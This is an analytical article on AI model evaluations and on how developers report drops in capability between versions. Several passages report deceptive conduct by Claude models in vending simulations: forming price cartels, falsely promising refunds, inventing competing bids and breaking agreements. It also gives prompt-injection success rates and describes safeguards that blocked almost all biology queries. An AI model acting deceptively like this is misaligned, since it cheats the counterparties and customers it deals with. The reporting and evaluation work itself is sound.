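The same token counts can be used to estimate each explanation's share of the gap. Opus 4.8 at High and Opus 4.7 at Max did a similar amount of reasoning, so memory loss should have affected them about equally, yet Opus 4.8 earned 47% less. The gap at Max is $7,945. Running Opus 4.8 at High removes about $2,800 of it, or 35%, and leaves about $5,150, for which the removed training is the best available explanation. This split is rough because an effort level may change more than the number of tokens, and because each balance averages a few very variable runs.

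Neither company has published the experiment that would confirm its explanation. Anthropic could train a version of Opus 4.8 with the business training restored. Andon Labs could run Opus 4.8 at Max effort with a larger memory, or report how much money went to scammers at each effort level. If the agent lost as much to scams at High as at Max, memory is probably not the reason it fell for them.

Some older evidence counts against the memory explanation. In the original test, Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when a model's memory filled up and when it failed, and they concluded that memory limits were not to blame. But those models were much weaker, and the old harness dropped the oldest messages as new ones came in, so the finding is of little use for judging a model whose history is compacted twice as often as its predecessor's.

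The two causes may also be connected. A model without business training may need to reason longer about each order, so removing that training may have caused some of the memory loss too.

### A possible charge for reasoning

A simpler possible explanation for Opus 4.8's losses at Max is that it was charged for its output tokens. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the agent's instructions mention a cost of $100 per million output tokens. If the simulation deducts this from the bank balance, long reasoning lowers the score even when every business decision is sound.

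If Opus 4.8 used 7 million reasoning tokens per run at High, using five times as many at Max would add 28 million tokens and cost an extra $2,800, equal to the whole difference between its two scores. The 7 million figure is plausible because a run's total output is 60 to 100 million tokens, according to the same summary.

This is only a possibility, because it rests on a machine-written summary and an assumed number of tokens. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs mentions the charge when explaining the result. Andon Labs could settle the question by publishing what each run spent on tokens. If the charge explained the difference, Opus 4.8 would have been no worse at business at Max than at High, only more expensive to run, which would still matter to customers who pay by the token.

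### How much of Opus 4.7's lead came from cheating

Opus 4.7 set a high standard partly by behaving badly. Andon Labs had reported that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a later model falsely telling a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and calls this very similar to what the company had seen from those three models.

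A lie like that can get a lower price, and an unpaid refund stays in the agent's bank balance. Some of the $10,937 may therefore have come from conduct that Anthropic wanted to stop, and losing that income would not mean Opus 4.8 was less capable. Nobody has measured how much of the money came from such conduct. Losing it probably does not explain most of the fall, since an honest business can still keep its machine full and avoid sending $9,000 to a fraudster.

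Opus 4.8 was not entirely honest either. Anthropic writes that Andon Labs found no clear instances of the concerning behaviour discussed in other recent cards. In its post, Andon Labs agrees that the deception and power-seeking had gone, but reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with competitors, though less often than earlier models. In one case it agreed to a cartel and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. The two statements may be compatible, because Anthropic was writing about Vending-Bench 2, where the agent has no competitors to collude with. Still, the card gives a more favourable impression of the model's behaviour than the post does.

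Andon Labs also looked at why the model refused to cheat. Opus 4.8 seemed to refuse because it might be punished, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often written about ethics. This weakens the case that Anthropic traded business skill for honesty, because at least some of the improvement may depend on the model expecting to be caught.

### Where the card reports the drop

In the executive summary, Anthropic claims superiority "across nearly all evaluations" and does not mention the vending business. It gives the cause of the fall on page 109, in the alignment assessment, and the balances on page 225, among the benchmarks for professional work.

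Anthropic cross-referenced the two later passages, so a reader who finds one can easily find the other. But the explanation comes under the heading "External testing from Andon Labs", where few people would look for a decision about training. In the benchmark section, Anthropic refers to it as a discussion of "Opus 4.7's relative performance", although Opus 4.8 was the model that had become worse.

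"Nearly all" is accurate, and a summary of such a long document has to leave out most individual results. But this result deserved inclusion more than most. The fall was 73% at the card's standard effort level, it came from a deliberate choice, and it affected skills that a company would need in any agent that buys things. The summary's paragraph on alignment reports that the new model is more honest, and it could have added that this improvement also led to the fall.

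The launch post was even less informative. In it, Anthropic promised "improvements across benchmarks" over Opus 4.7. A company using Opus 4.7 to deal with suppliers could have upgraded based on the post and the executive summary without learning that the new model was easier to cheat.

In section 6.2.5, Anthropic explains the drop more candidly than most such explanations do. It admits that its training had made the previous model less honest, says what it removed, and adds that it is working on a way to restore the business skills. A later section discusses whether a card that mainly covers safety should report lost business skills at all.

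### What the Opus 4.7 card had disclosed

When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, the training section of the model's system card did not mention the business training. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026), a Chinese translation, the section lists public web data, other datasets and synthetic data, followed by substantial further training to align the model's behaviour with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its intended values. If Anthropic had described the business training then, outsiders might have linked it to the model's dishonesty in the simulation.

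The training is also missing from a list of Anthropic's main concerns at the time. Anthropic had Mythos Preview review a draft of the card's alignment section, and Natural20's newsletter *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* quotes the review. According to the review, the concerns that had received the most attention inside the company were the model's awareness of being tested, a finding that it became more deceptive when researchers suppressed that awareness, and worse results on some kinds of misuse.

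These two passages don't mention the training, although a reader would most expect to find it there. The card is 231 pages long and could mention it elsewhere, so Anthropic may not have left it out. Anthropic writes that it "discovered" the training's link to dishonesty but doesn't say when. If it did so after April, it could have disclosed the training in the Opus 4.7 card but not this side effect.

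Readers learned that Opus 4.7 had special preparation for this kind of test only when Opus 4.8 did badly without it. Before that, Opus 4.7's score of $10,937 looked like evidence of general ability. Some of Opus 4.8's apparent decline may therefore come from losing an advantage that no card had explained.

### Weaker resistance to prompt injection

Anthropic treated another decline differently. In the executive summary, it acknowledges that Opus 4.8 is less resistant to prompt injection than Opus 4.7, but adds that its safeguards close the gap "in practice". The safeguards are mainly small detectors that monitor the model's internal activity for signs of an attack.

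The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded with the models' reasoning switched on. Lower is better.

| Test | Safeguards | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, within 100 attempts | Off | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| Coding, first attempt | Off | 2.34% | 7.03% |
| Coding, first attempt | On | 0.43% | 2.09% |
| Computer use, first attempt | Off | 0.46% | 7.14% |
| Computer use, first attempt | On | 0.61% | 5.11% |
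| Browser use, all attempts | Off | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| Browser use, all attempts | On | 4.2% | 0.5% |

These results support the admission more than the reassurance. With safeguards on, attackers' first attempts succeeded nearly five times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 4.7 in coding, and about eight times as often in computer use, where the agent works with a mouse and keyboard. Anthropic calls the coding result "a slight regression". When attackers had 200 attempts in computer use, still with safeguards on, they succeeded in 8 of 14 test cases against Opus 4.8 and 2 of 14 against Opus 4.7. Fourteen cases are too few for a precise comparison, but they give no sign that the gap between the models has closed.

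Opus 4.8 did better only in the browser test, which may have favoured it. Professional attackers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried the same attacks on the other models. Anthropic warns that the results may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also ran a one-week contest in which experts competed for prizes by attacking several models without knowing which was which. Opus 4.8 again came between Opus 4.7 and the weaker Sonnet 4.6, and ahead of comparable models from other companies. So customers would probably have gained some protection by switching from a competitor, but lost some by upgrading from Opus 4.7.

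### Whether the two declines share a cause

Removing the training may have made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable to prompt injections as well as to scammers. Anthropic describes part of that training as training for robustness against adversarial agents, and fraudulent suppliers and prompt injections can both manipulate an agent through text it reads while working. Both declines appeared in the same release.

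Spotting a scam supplier and resisting a prompt injection are different tasks. The supplier makes an open offer, and the agent needs commercial judgement to see that it is a bad one. To resist a prompt injection, the agent has to recognise that a command came from someone other than the user, with no right to give it. Training on one task won't necessarily help with the other. If there were a single cause, we would also expect worse results everywhere, but Opus 4.8 did better in the browser, though on attacks that may have suited it.

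Anthropic points to another explanation. Opus 4.8 is less likely than its predecessor to mistake harmless content for an attack, and the company believes the model strikes a better balance between security and false alarms. On this view, Anthropic made the model less suspicious and accepted some extra risk. Both explanations could be true, because a model with less practice against adversaries might well raise fewer false alarms.

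Other tests give mixed evidence on whether Opus 4.8 is less suspicious in general. It refused 81.7% of harmful computer tasks, down from 89.3% for Opus 4.7, and Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the new model starting work without examining the purpose of the request. But in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, refusals of malicious requests rose from 91.2% to 95.1%. Anthropic connects the removed training only to the vending results. Removing it could plausibly have lowered refusals of harmful computer tasks too, but confirming this would require testing the same model with and without the training.

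### Fable 5 and Opus 5 on the same test

Anthropic's next release, Fable 5, still earned less than Opus 4.7 at every effort level, Andon Labs reported on 9 June 2026. In the Arena, it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. However, it achieved the best result of any model on Blueprint-Bench, so it had not fallen behind in general.

Fable 5 scored in roughly the same range at every effort level, well below Opus 4.7. The sharp drop from High to Max was therefore specific to Opus 4.8, which fits the idea that the model's unusually long reasoning caused it. Fable 5's scores also show that a recent Claude model can do poorly on this test at any effort level.

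Fable 5's results also show that dishonesty does not guarantee profit. Andon Labs found that the model had returned to negotiating deceptively and trying to dominate competitors. In separate business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.7 had led mainly because it cheated, Fable 5 should have come closer to matching it.

Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, set a new record with an average balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). That is almost four times as much as Opus 4.8 earned at Max, but only about 2% more than Opus 4.7 earned, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

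Higher profits and dishonest behavior both returned with Opus 5. It made up bids from competing suppliers to get better prices. In the Arena, it broke 11 agreements with other agents, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. It abandoned a pact with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while Kimi K3 lost business to cheaper competitors. Unlike Opus 4.6, it did not falsely promise refunds, but it ignored complaints from customers who were owed money.

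In Anthropic's own tests, by contrast, Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among the company's recent models, according to release materials cited by TechFeed. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic's audit covers many kinds of situation, while the vending test rewards only profit. When it released Opus 4.8, Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business ability while keeping the model honest. In the vending simulation, at least, Opus 5 was better at business but did not stay honest.

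## Other drops between versions and how they escape notice

Readers could follow the fall in Opus 4.8's vending income because Anthropic published both models' balances and gave a reason. Other drops are harder to see because a developer may stop reporting a benchmark, report a lower score without comment, change the test or the older model's score, replace a chart after launch, or test a version it never releases. Developers also do all of these things for ordinary reasons, and the public record seldom shows the reason in a given case.

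### Benchmarks that leave the table

Google's chief executive, Pichai, introduced Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. In the same post, the heads of Google DeepMind cited the model's first place on Vending-Bench 2, a test of running a vending business, as evidence that it could plan over long periods. Its successor came three months later. The successor's model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), gives 19 results for both models, but Vending-Bench 2 is not among them.

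Neither document shows whether Gemini 3.1 Pro earned more or less than Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have preferred other tests of long tasks. It included APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work, on which the score rose from 18.4% to 33.5%. Google also published unflattering comparisons with rivals. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, credits it with including benchmarks that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 won. On GDPval-AA, a test of expert tasks, Google listed a rating of 1,317 for its own model and 1,633 for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. But reporting losses to a rival doesn't show that Google would also report a loss to its own previous model.

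Google has since brought the vending test back. As of December 2026, Google DeepMind's page for the Gemini 4 family lists a balance of $16,484 for Gemini 4 Carbon, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's $15,515, and $14,549 for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5's $11,165. The table for Gemini 4 Neon has no vending row. So Google has featured the benchmark when one of its models came first and omitted it for two others. This pattern is consistent with choosing tests by score, but Google also publishes results in which its models trail. For example, it reports Neon's scores on two coding benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and FrontierCode 2.0, where Opus 5.5 is narrowly ahead.

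An outside test of Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer the question if the tester states exactly which version it ran. Google's developer page *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* lists a standard version and a separate one for people who combine bash commands with their own tools, and a score for one may not hold for the other.

OpenAI changed its tests of professional work twice in a few months. When it launched GPT-5.5, it reported that the model matched or beat human workers on about 85% of GDPval tasks, according to Glitchwire's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, its fastest model yet for intelligence-bottlenecked work*. OpenAI's July launch post, *GPT-5.6* (2026), used GDPval-AA v2 instead, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a rating of 1,748 and GPT-5.5 had 1,494. In September, OpenAI included neither version in its tables for GPT-6 Astra.

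The September tables lack many other rows from July. Ten of the missing rows included a competitor's score, not counting benchmarks that OpenAI replaced with a newer version. Sol trailed a Claude model on five of them: GDPval-AA, the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, Toolathlon, and two lengths of GraphWalks, a test of finding connections in very long texts. Sol led on the other five, which covered consulting, finance, mathematics, images and documents. OpenAI would probably have kept more of the second group if it had been removing embarrassing rows, so the even split suggests that it was rotating its tests. The split doesn't show whether Astra did better or worse than Sol on any of the ten.

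Astra beat Sol on all 33 ability benchmarks for which OpenAI gives both scores. This could be because Astra is a much better model, or because OpenAI left out benchmarks on which it scored lower. Most of the gains are large enough to make the first explanation plausible. But six are smaller than 1.5 points, and it would not have been surprising if Astra had scored lower than Sol on one or two of those.

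Sometimes a system card gives only one of the two scores needed for a comparison. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools. The cell for Sol is empty, and the 65.0% next to it is Claude Fable 5.1's score. OpenAI had not reported a score for Sol in July either. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro lists GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, at 45.5% with search and code tools, so Astra has probably improved on that model, but Sol could have scored above or below Astra. The simplest explanation for the missing score is that OpenAI may never have run Sol on the test.

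Google's table for Gemini 4 Neon compares it only with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, not with any earlier Gemini model. Carbon's scores are in a separate table further down. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests long professional workflows, Carbon scored 77.4% and Neon 75.8%. On GraphWalks, Carbon scored 96.2% and Neon 95.2%. Opus 5.5's score on each test is the same in both tables, which suggests that the test conditions had not changed. The differences are small, Neon is ahead on most of the other shared rows, and Google does not call Carbon Neon's predecessor. Still, a customer moving from Carbon to Neon would want to know about these drops, and can find them only by comparing the two tables.

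### Lower scores that only a table shows

The chart Anthropic published with Opus 4.7 in April 2026 showed the model scoring lower than Opus 4.6 on two benchmarks. Scores fell from 83.7% to 79.3% on BrowseComp, a web research test, and from 73.8% to 73.1% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws. The security blog post *Two Red Bars. Read the chart end to end* picked out both drops from a chart of eleven benchmarks, while early reviews of the model were glowing. It recommended using Opus 4.7 for most work but keeping Opus 4.6 for offensive security and for agents that search the web before they act.

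The post attributes the 0.7-point fall on CyberGym to a business decision. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, a stronger model for security work that scored 83.1%, only to invited customers. But a company can hold back a stronger model without weakening the one it sells to everyone. The fall is also small enough to be chance, and a business decision does not explain the larger fall on BrowseComp, where Anthropic had no obvious reason to want a worse model.

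After a drop like the one on BrowseComp, a recovery can look like new progress. Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% on the test, five points more than Opus 4.7 at its launch but only 0.6 points more than Opus 4.6. Readers who compare each model only with its predecessor will see a five-point improvement, although nearly all of it was a return to the earlier level. These differences are approximate because Anthropic may have changed its method between the three releases. Adding a column for the model before last to the results tables would make such recoveries visible.

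Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro has a smaller example. On MMMU-Pro, which tests understanding of images and text together, the model scored 80.5%, against 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, a result Google had advertised when it launched the older model. Above the table, Google says the new model significantly outperforms the old one on benchmarks that need reasoning and multimodal ability, which MMMU-Pro measures. Of the 19 results in the card, 17 rose, one stayed the same and this one fell, so the claim is fair for the table as a whole. The half-point drop could also easily be due to chance.

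The card's section on known limitations contains only a reference to the Gemini 3 Pro card. Google does the same for training data, architecture and acceptable uses, which saves repetition where nothing has changed. This doesn't work as well for limitations, because a weakness that first appears in the new model cannot be in a card written for the old one.

OpenAI's tables also show a drop, from 74.0% for GPT-5.5 to 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, on the longest setting of MRCR. This test measures whether a model can find the right item among several similar ones in a very long conversation. At half that length, the score rose from 81.5% for GPT-5.5 to 91.5% for Sol. By September the drop mattered little, because Astra scored 96.3% on the longest setting.

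The largest drop reported without comment in these recent tables is probably on RiemannBench, a mathematics test, where Gemini 4 Carbon scored 72.0% and the earlier Argon scored 76.0%. Carbon beat Argon on all 15 other benchmarks for which Google gives both scores. One four-point drop among 16 benchmarks could easily be chance, and Google may have thought it too minor to discuss.

Lack of space is a weak excuse for not mentioning any of these drops. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI says that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. It attributes the decline to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simple tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Two sentences like these beside a lower ability score would be enough for most readers.

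### Moving baselines

When a test changes, readers can no longer compare new scores directly with old ones. Vals AI's harder version of Finance Agent lowered Opus 4.7's score, and Anthropic's repaired setup for OSWorld-Verified raised the scores of its older models. Both causes are known and benign, and in each case Anthropic ran the older model under the new conditions.

OpenAI's two launch posts show how often a baseline score changes. The table compares the scores OpenAI gave Sol in July with those it gave in September.

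| Benchmark | Sol, July | Sol, September | Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| ExploitBench | 73.5% | 78.5% | 100.0% |
| GeneBench Pro | 28.7% | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 17.8% | 99.9% |
| ExploitGym | 33.7% | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| MedChemBench | 48.3% | 47.4% | 49.3% |

The first two rows and ExploitGym test hacking ability. On SEC-Bench Pro, Astra's lead is 14.2 points over Sol's July score but 6.3 points over Sol's September score. On MedChemBench, a chemistry test, Astra's lead is larger over the September score, at 1.9 points compared with 1.0 over the July score.

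Deliberate manipulation is unlikely, because OpenAI raised four of these six scores for the older model, which made Astra's progress look smaller. OpenAI's general note that it takes older models' scores from their latest versions may explain some of the changes. Sol's lower score on ExploitGym is harder to explain. OpenAI gave the model six hours per task in July and removed the limit in September, which should have helped if it made any difference. OpenAI says the models are fast enough for the limit to matter little, so chance or some other change in the setup must account for the fall.

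Astra beats both Sol's old and new scores in every row, so the changes to Sol's scores don't hide a drop here. But those changes are large compared with many of the differences that developers report between versions. For example, Astra leads Sol by only 0.4 points on LifeSciBench, a test of biology research tasks. If Sol's score on that test had changed as much as its GeneBench Pro score did, a small improvement could have become a drop, or the reverse.

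OpenAI also discloses a case in which a test's turn limit lowered the older model's score. In an experiment with 20 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. According to a footnote, Sol often reached the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, and it scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Astra's lead is large either way, but the main table still gives 5.5%, so a reader who misses the footnote will think Astra scored seven times as high as Sol instead of about three and a half times.

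Google's page for Gemini 4 gives two RiemannBench scores for Claude Opus 5.5, 69.6% in Carbon's table and 80.0% in Neon's. Google uses the same benchmark name in both tables and adds no note. Since the same model gained 10.4 points, the test or the setup probably changed. Carbon's 72.0% and Neon's 84.0% therefore cannot show how much Google's models improved, and most of the 12-point difference may come from the same change.

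When a competitor's score appears in two tables, it can show which results are comparable, as it also does for SWE-sweep, a coding benchmark. Carbon scored 9.6%. Neon scored 39.0% when each model ran in its own provider's harness and 12.8% in a simpler shared harness. Opus 5.5 scored 3.6% both in Carbon's table and in the shared harness in Neon's, so Google very likely used that harness for Carbon. Carbon's 9.6% is therefore best compared with Neon's 12.8%. A reader who used the 39.0% instead would think Neon was four times as good as Carbon.

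Comparing headline figures can suggest a drop that never happened. In the text of its July post, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.2% on BrowseComp, and in September Astra scored 91.5%. The July table shows that the 92.2% came from Sol's "ultra" setting, which runs four agents in parallel by default. A single Sol agent scored 90.4%, which OpenAI uses as the baseline for Astra. Astra is therefore slightly better than a single Sol agent. To compare Astra with ultra, customers who had been paying for ultra would need a result for several Astra agents, which the September table does not include.

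Google warns in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card that it has improved its automatic safety tests, so their results are not comparable with those in earlier cards. It therefore reports only the change from Gemini 3 Pro. But one footnote to the table of changes names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the comparison for tone and instruction-following, and another mentions the card for 2.5 Flash-Lite. These references are probably left over from older cards, and they make it unclear which model is the baseline, at least for tone.

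Finally, the older model can change while customers are using it. *Two Red Bars. Read the chart end to end* points out that a company can alter a model's instructions, filters or routing without changing its name. If the old model gets worse in the weeks before a launch, the new one will look better in a side-by-side trial than it would have a month earlier. *Two Red Bars* offers no evidence that Anthropic or anyone else has deliberately made an old model worse before a launch. It suggests that customers save the old model's answers to a sample of their own requests well before a launch, then run the same requests on the new model. This works whatever caused the old model to change.

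### A chart replaced after launch

Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Sonnet 5*, originally included a chart of the model's BrowseComp scores against the cost of running it. Anthropic later replaced the chart and rewrote the surrounding text. According to a changelog entry dated June 30, 2026, at the foot of the post, the original chart used a simpler method than Anthropic's standard one for search tests and underestimated Sonnet 5's performance. The new chart uses the method from the system card, with a budget of 10 million tokens, compaction of older material, and a tool that lets the model call other tools from code.

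The original chart showed Sonnet 5 behind Opus 4.8, a larger and more expensive model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026) reported in a July 1 update that the corrected figures put the two roughly level. Neither version of the chart is known to have shown Sonnet 5 below its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, so this was not a capability drop. But a developer could remove a real drop from a launch post in the same way.

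In *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad*, the software developer Schmalbach accepts that the new method may be better but accuses Anthropic of tampering with its evidence. The old chart's cost axis ended at about $10 and the new one's ends at $50, which gives Sonnet 5 more room to catch up. Schmalbach wanted Anthropic to publish both charts, the data behind them and the exact differences in method.

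The public evidence favours Anthropic's explanation. The new chart matches a method that Anthropic had described in the system card before the criticism. The longer axis also fits the larger budget. At Sonnet 5's prices, 10 million tokens cost between $20 and $100 before any discounts, depending on the mix of input and output tokens, so a chart that stopped at $10 could hardly have covered the most expensive runs. Anthropic also dated and explained the change on the same page, so "tampering" is too strong a word for it.

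Even so, Schmalbach's request is reasonable. The post no longer shows the old chart or its figures, so readers have to rely on screenshots to see how much changed. Similarly, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores without giving the old ones.

Honest corrections can also bias published scores. A company whose new model does unexpectedly badly will look for a mistake in the test, and often find one. It has less reason to check a result that is unexpectedly good. So even if every correction is right, the company will fix more of the errors that lower the new model's scores than of those that raise them, and the published scores will end up a little too high. One chart cannot show whether this happened at Anthropic. A log of every correction, with old and new values, would let outsiders count how many raised a score and how many lowered one.

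### The tested model and the released one

Training often continues after testing has begun, so developers don't always test the version they release. OpenAI's o1 card of December 2024 describes an early example. The company ran its tests for catastrophic risk on a near-final version, trained the model further to follow instructions and formats better, and judged that the earlier results still applied. That judgement may well have been right, but the earlier tests could not have shown any decline caused by the later training.

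Anthropic still occasionally tests a version other than the final model. For ProgramBench, it used a near-final snapshot of Opus 4.8, possibly because long agentic tests are slow and expensive to repeat. It disclosed this, so readers know to treat that score with more caution.

In current launch posts, the difference more often lies in the setup around the model. OpenAI tested Astra in its research environment or through the API, the service for developers, and warns that ChatGPT's different instructions and tools may lead to slightly different answers. For each benchmark, it reports the best score at any effort level. On FrontierCode, it gave Astra extra instructions about writing clean code. OpenAI did not tune these for the test, and they are similar to part of what the model receives in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, but people who use Astra through the API have to write such instructions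 themselves.

Two versions of a model can also share a name. A footnote to the Astra post says that "GPT-5.6 Sol" in the tables means the version in the API, Codex and ChatGPT Work, and that the version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations is "slightly different". OpenAI had published a separate update on its GPT-5.6 models in August. Anyone who used Sol only for conversation and then switched to Astra was therefore comparing two products that OpenAI had not measured in those tables. The differences may be trivial, as the footnote implies, but readers can't confirm that from the published scores.

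In February 2026, Google announced an upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing power on each answer, and reported a score of 84.6% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. Because of the name, observers first assumed that it ran on Gemini 3 Pro. According to thezvi, it was actually a configuration of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which helps explain the jump in scores. Google reported different benchmarks for Deep Think and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so thezvi found it hard to tell how much the mode itself contributed. It would have been equally hard to find any test on which Deep Think did worse than the ordinary model.

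Google published one such result in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card. In its tests of hacking ability, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it when Google accounted for the cost of running each mode. Google included this result because it assesses hacking as a possible catastrophic risk. The card's table of ordinary benchmarks covers only the standard mode.

Mismatches also affect the scores a table gives for rival models. For two benchmarks, the scores OpenAI lists for Fable come from Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. OpenAI discloses this, and it is a fair way to measure the underlying ability, but Fable users may not get those results.

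None of this evidence suggests that a developer tested one version to hide the weakness of another, but it does not rule out a difference between the two. The only direct check is to rerun a sample of the tests on the product customers receive, with its usual settings.

### Why fuller reporting makes a developer look worse

A drop is visible only if the developer, or someone else, has published both the old and new scores. The number of visible drops therefore depends on how much a developer publishes as well as how often its models get worse.

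Suppose two developers each run 100 tests on a new model and its predecessor, and each finds that ten scores drop. The first publishes 90 of the comparisons and the second publishes 20, each choosing them without looking at the results. On average, readers will see nine drops from the first developer and two from the second. The second developer's model will look much better, even though just as many of its scores dropped and the developer hid nothing on purpose. If the second developer deliberately leaves out the drops, readers will see none.

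Dividing the number of drops by the number of published comparisons solves the first problem. It gives 10% for both developers, as long as the second chose its tests without knowing the results. It doesn't correct for selective reporting, because a developer that omits all its drops has a rate of zero.

The launch tables and cards in this section illustrate how little a raw count means.

| New model and predecessor | Ability scores compared | Falls |
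|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 | 11 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | 16 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and any earlier Gemini | 0 | 0 |

Opus 4.7 has the worst record in the table and Neon is tied for the best, but Neon's zero comes from a table with no comparisons. Astra's zero is better evidence because it covers 33 tests. The figures still can't be used to rank the companies, because each developer chose its own tests, and the tests differ in difficulty and subject.

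Developers have a reason to publish less, because fuller reporting reveals more drops in performance. When Google released the upgraded Deep Think without safety results, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin warned, in a comment quoted by thezvi, of "really bad incentives" if companies that don't publish results avoid the scrutiny given to those that do. Google later said that it had run additional tests and would share them. Calvin was writing about safety, but his argument applies equally to drops in capability. Anthropic's dated correction to the Sonnet 5 chart drew an accusation of tampering, and fewer people might have noticed the change if the company had made it without a note.

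Critics can reduce the damage by treating a missing comparison as a fault in itself and by giving developers credit when they publish a lower score. *Two Red Bars*, for example, praises Anthropic for a chart in which two scores went down, which it calls rare.

Competitors can also fill some of the gaps, because they have an incentive to publish a rival's bad results. Opus 5 set a record on Vending-Bench 2 in July with an average of $11,182. Google DeepMind's table for Gemini 4 Carbon lists $9,235 for the later Opus 5.5, about 17% less. This may be another drop in the same skill that Opus 4.8 had lost. But the table doesn't give the effort level or number of runs, and either could account for a difference of that size on this test.

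## Drops caused by safeguards and product changes

A product can start giving worse answers even though the model inside it has exactly the same weights, the numbers that training sets. Developers surround a model with other parts and can change them at any time:

- A classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers, can block a request or trigger a fallback.
- A lower default effort level can make answers worse.
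- A system prompt, the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation, can contain a line that harms the model's work.
- A fault in the harness can delete information that the model needs.

Anthropic's products had all four problems between March and August 2026. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic's own accounts and from outside tests of its models, so it doesn't show whether other developers' products were steadier.

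### Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) and frontier AI development. According to section 1.5 of the system card, what happens to a flagged request depends on how the customer reaches the model. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request goes to Opus 4.8 and the user gets a notice. In the API, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback. A harmless biology question that gets flagged could therefore be answered by Opus 4.8 in the app but go unanswered through the API.

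Anthropic writes in the card's executive summary that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 when the classifiers do not trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 when they do. It warned in the launch post that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and put the average at less than 5% of sessions.

The card was less clear about how much help with biology customers would lose. Its discussion of biological risk describes classifiers that "restrict access to frontier research capabilities in biology". Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so that everyone else could have it sooner. A nurse or a biology teacher could not have guessed this from an average across all sessions. Anthropic knew about the blocking at launch, so the card could have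 given a separate rate for each subject.

### How the counting rule changed Fable 5's rank

Outside testers had to decide how to handle requests that Fable 5 never answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, collects their results from the days after the launch.

| Test | How the testers counted | Fable 5's result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Opus 4.8's answers included | 64.9, first place |
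| Vals Index | Opus 4.8's answers included | 75.14% |
| Vals Index | Refusals count as failures | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | Opus 4.8's answers included | 93.18%, second place |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | Refusals count as failures | 55.56%, 94th place |
| Agents' Last Exam | Only tasks Fable 5 completed itself | 22.8%, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks with help from Opus 4.8 included | 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5 |

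The rule has little effect on a broad index but a very large effect on a science test. The two GPQA Diamond scores differ by 37.6 points, or about 75 of the 198 questions. The classifiers blocked these questions, and Opus 4.8 then answered them correctly. Since Opus 4.8 gets about 94% of the test right, the classifiers probably blocked around 80 questions. Fable 5 answered about 93% of the other 118 or so correctly, roughly the same as any leading model. The whole fall therefore came from questions that never reached the model, so its 94th place doesn't measure its knowledge of science.

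It does describe what some customers received. A developer who used the API without a fallback would have got no answer to about 40% of these questions. Someone who asked them in the app would have got the service that scored 93%, in which Opus 4.8 answered many of the questions. Neither score was useful to people who wanted to know how capable the underlying model was. They needed results for Mythos 5, which outsiders could not test.

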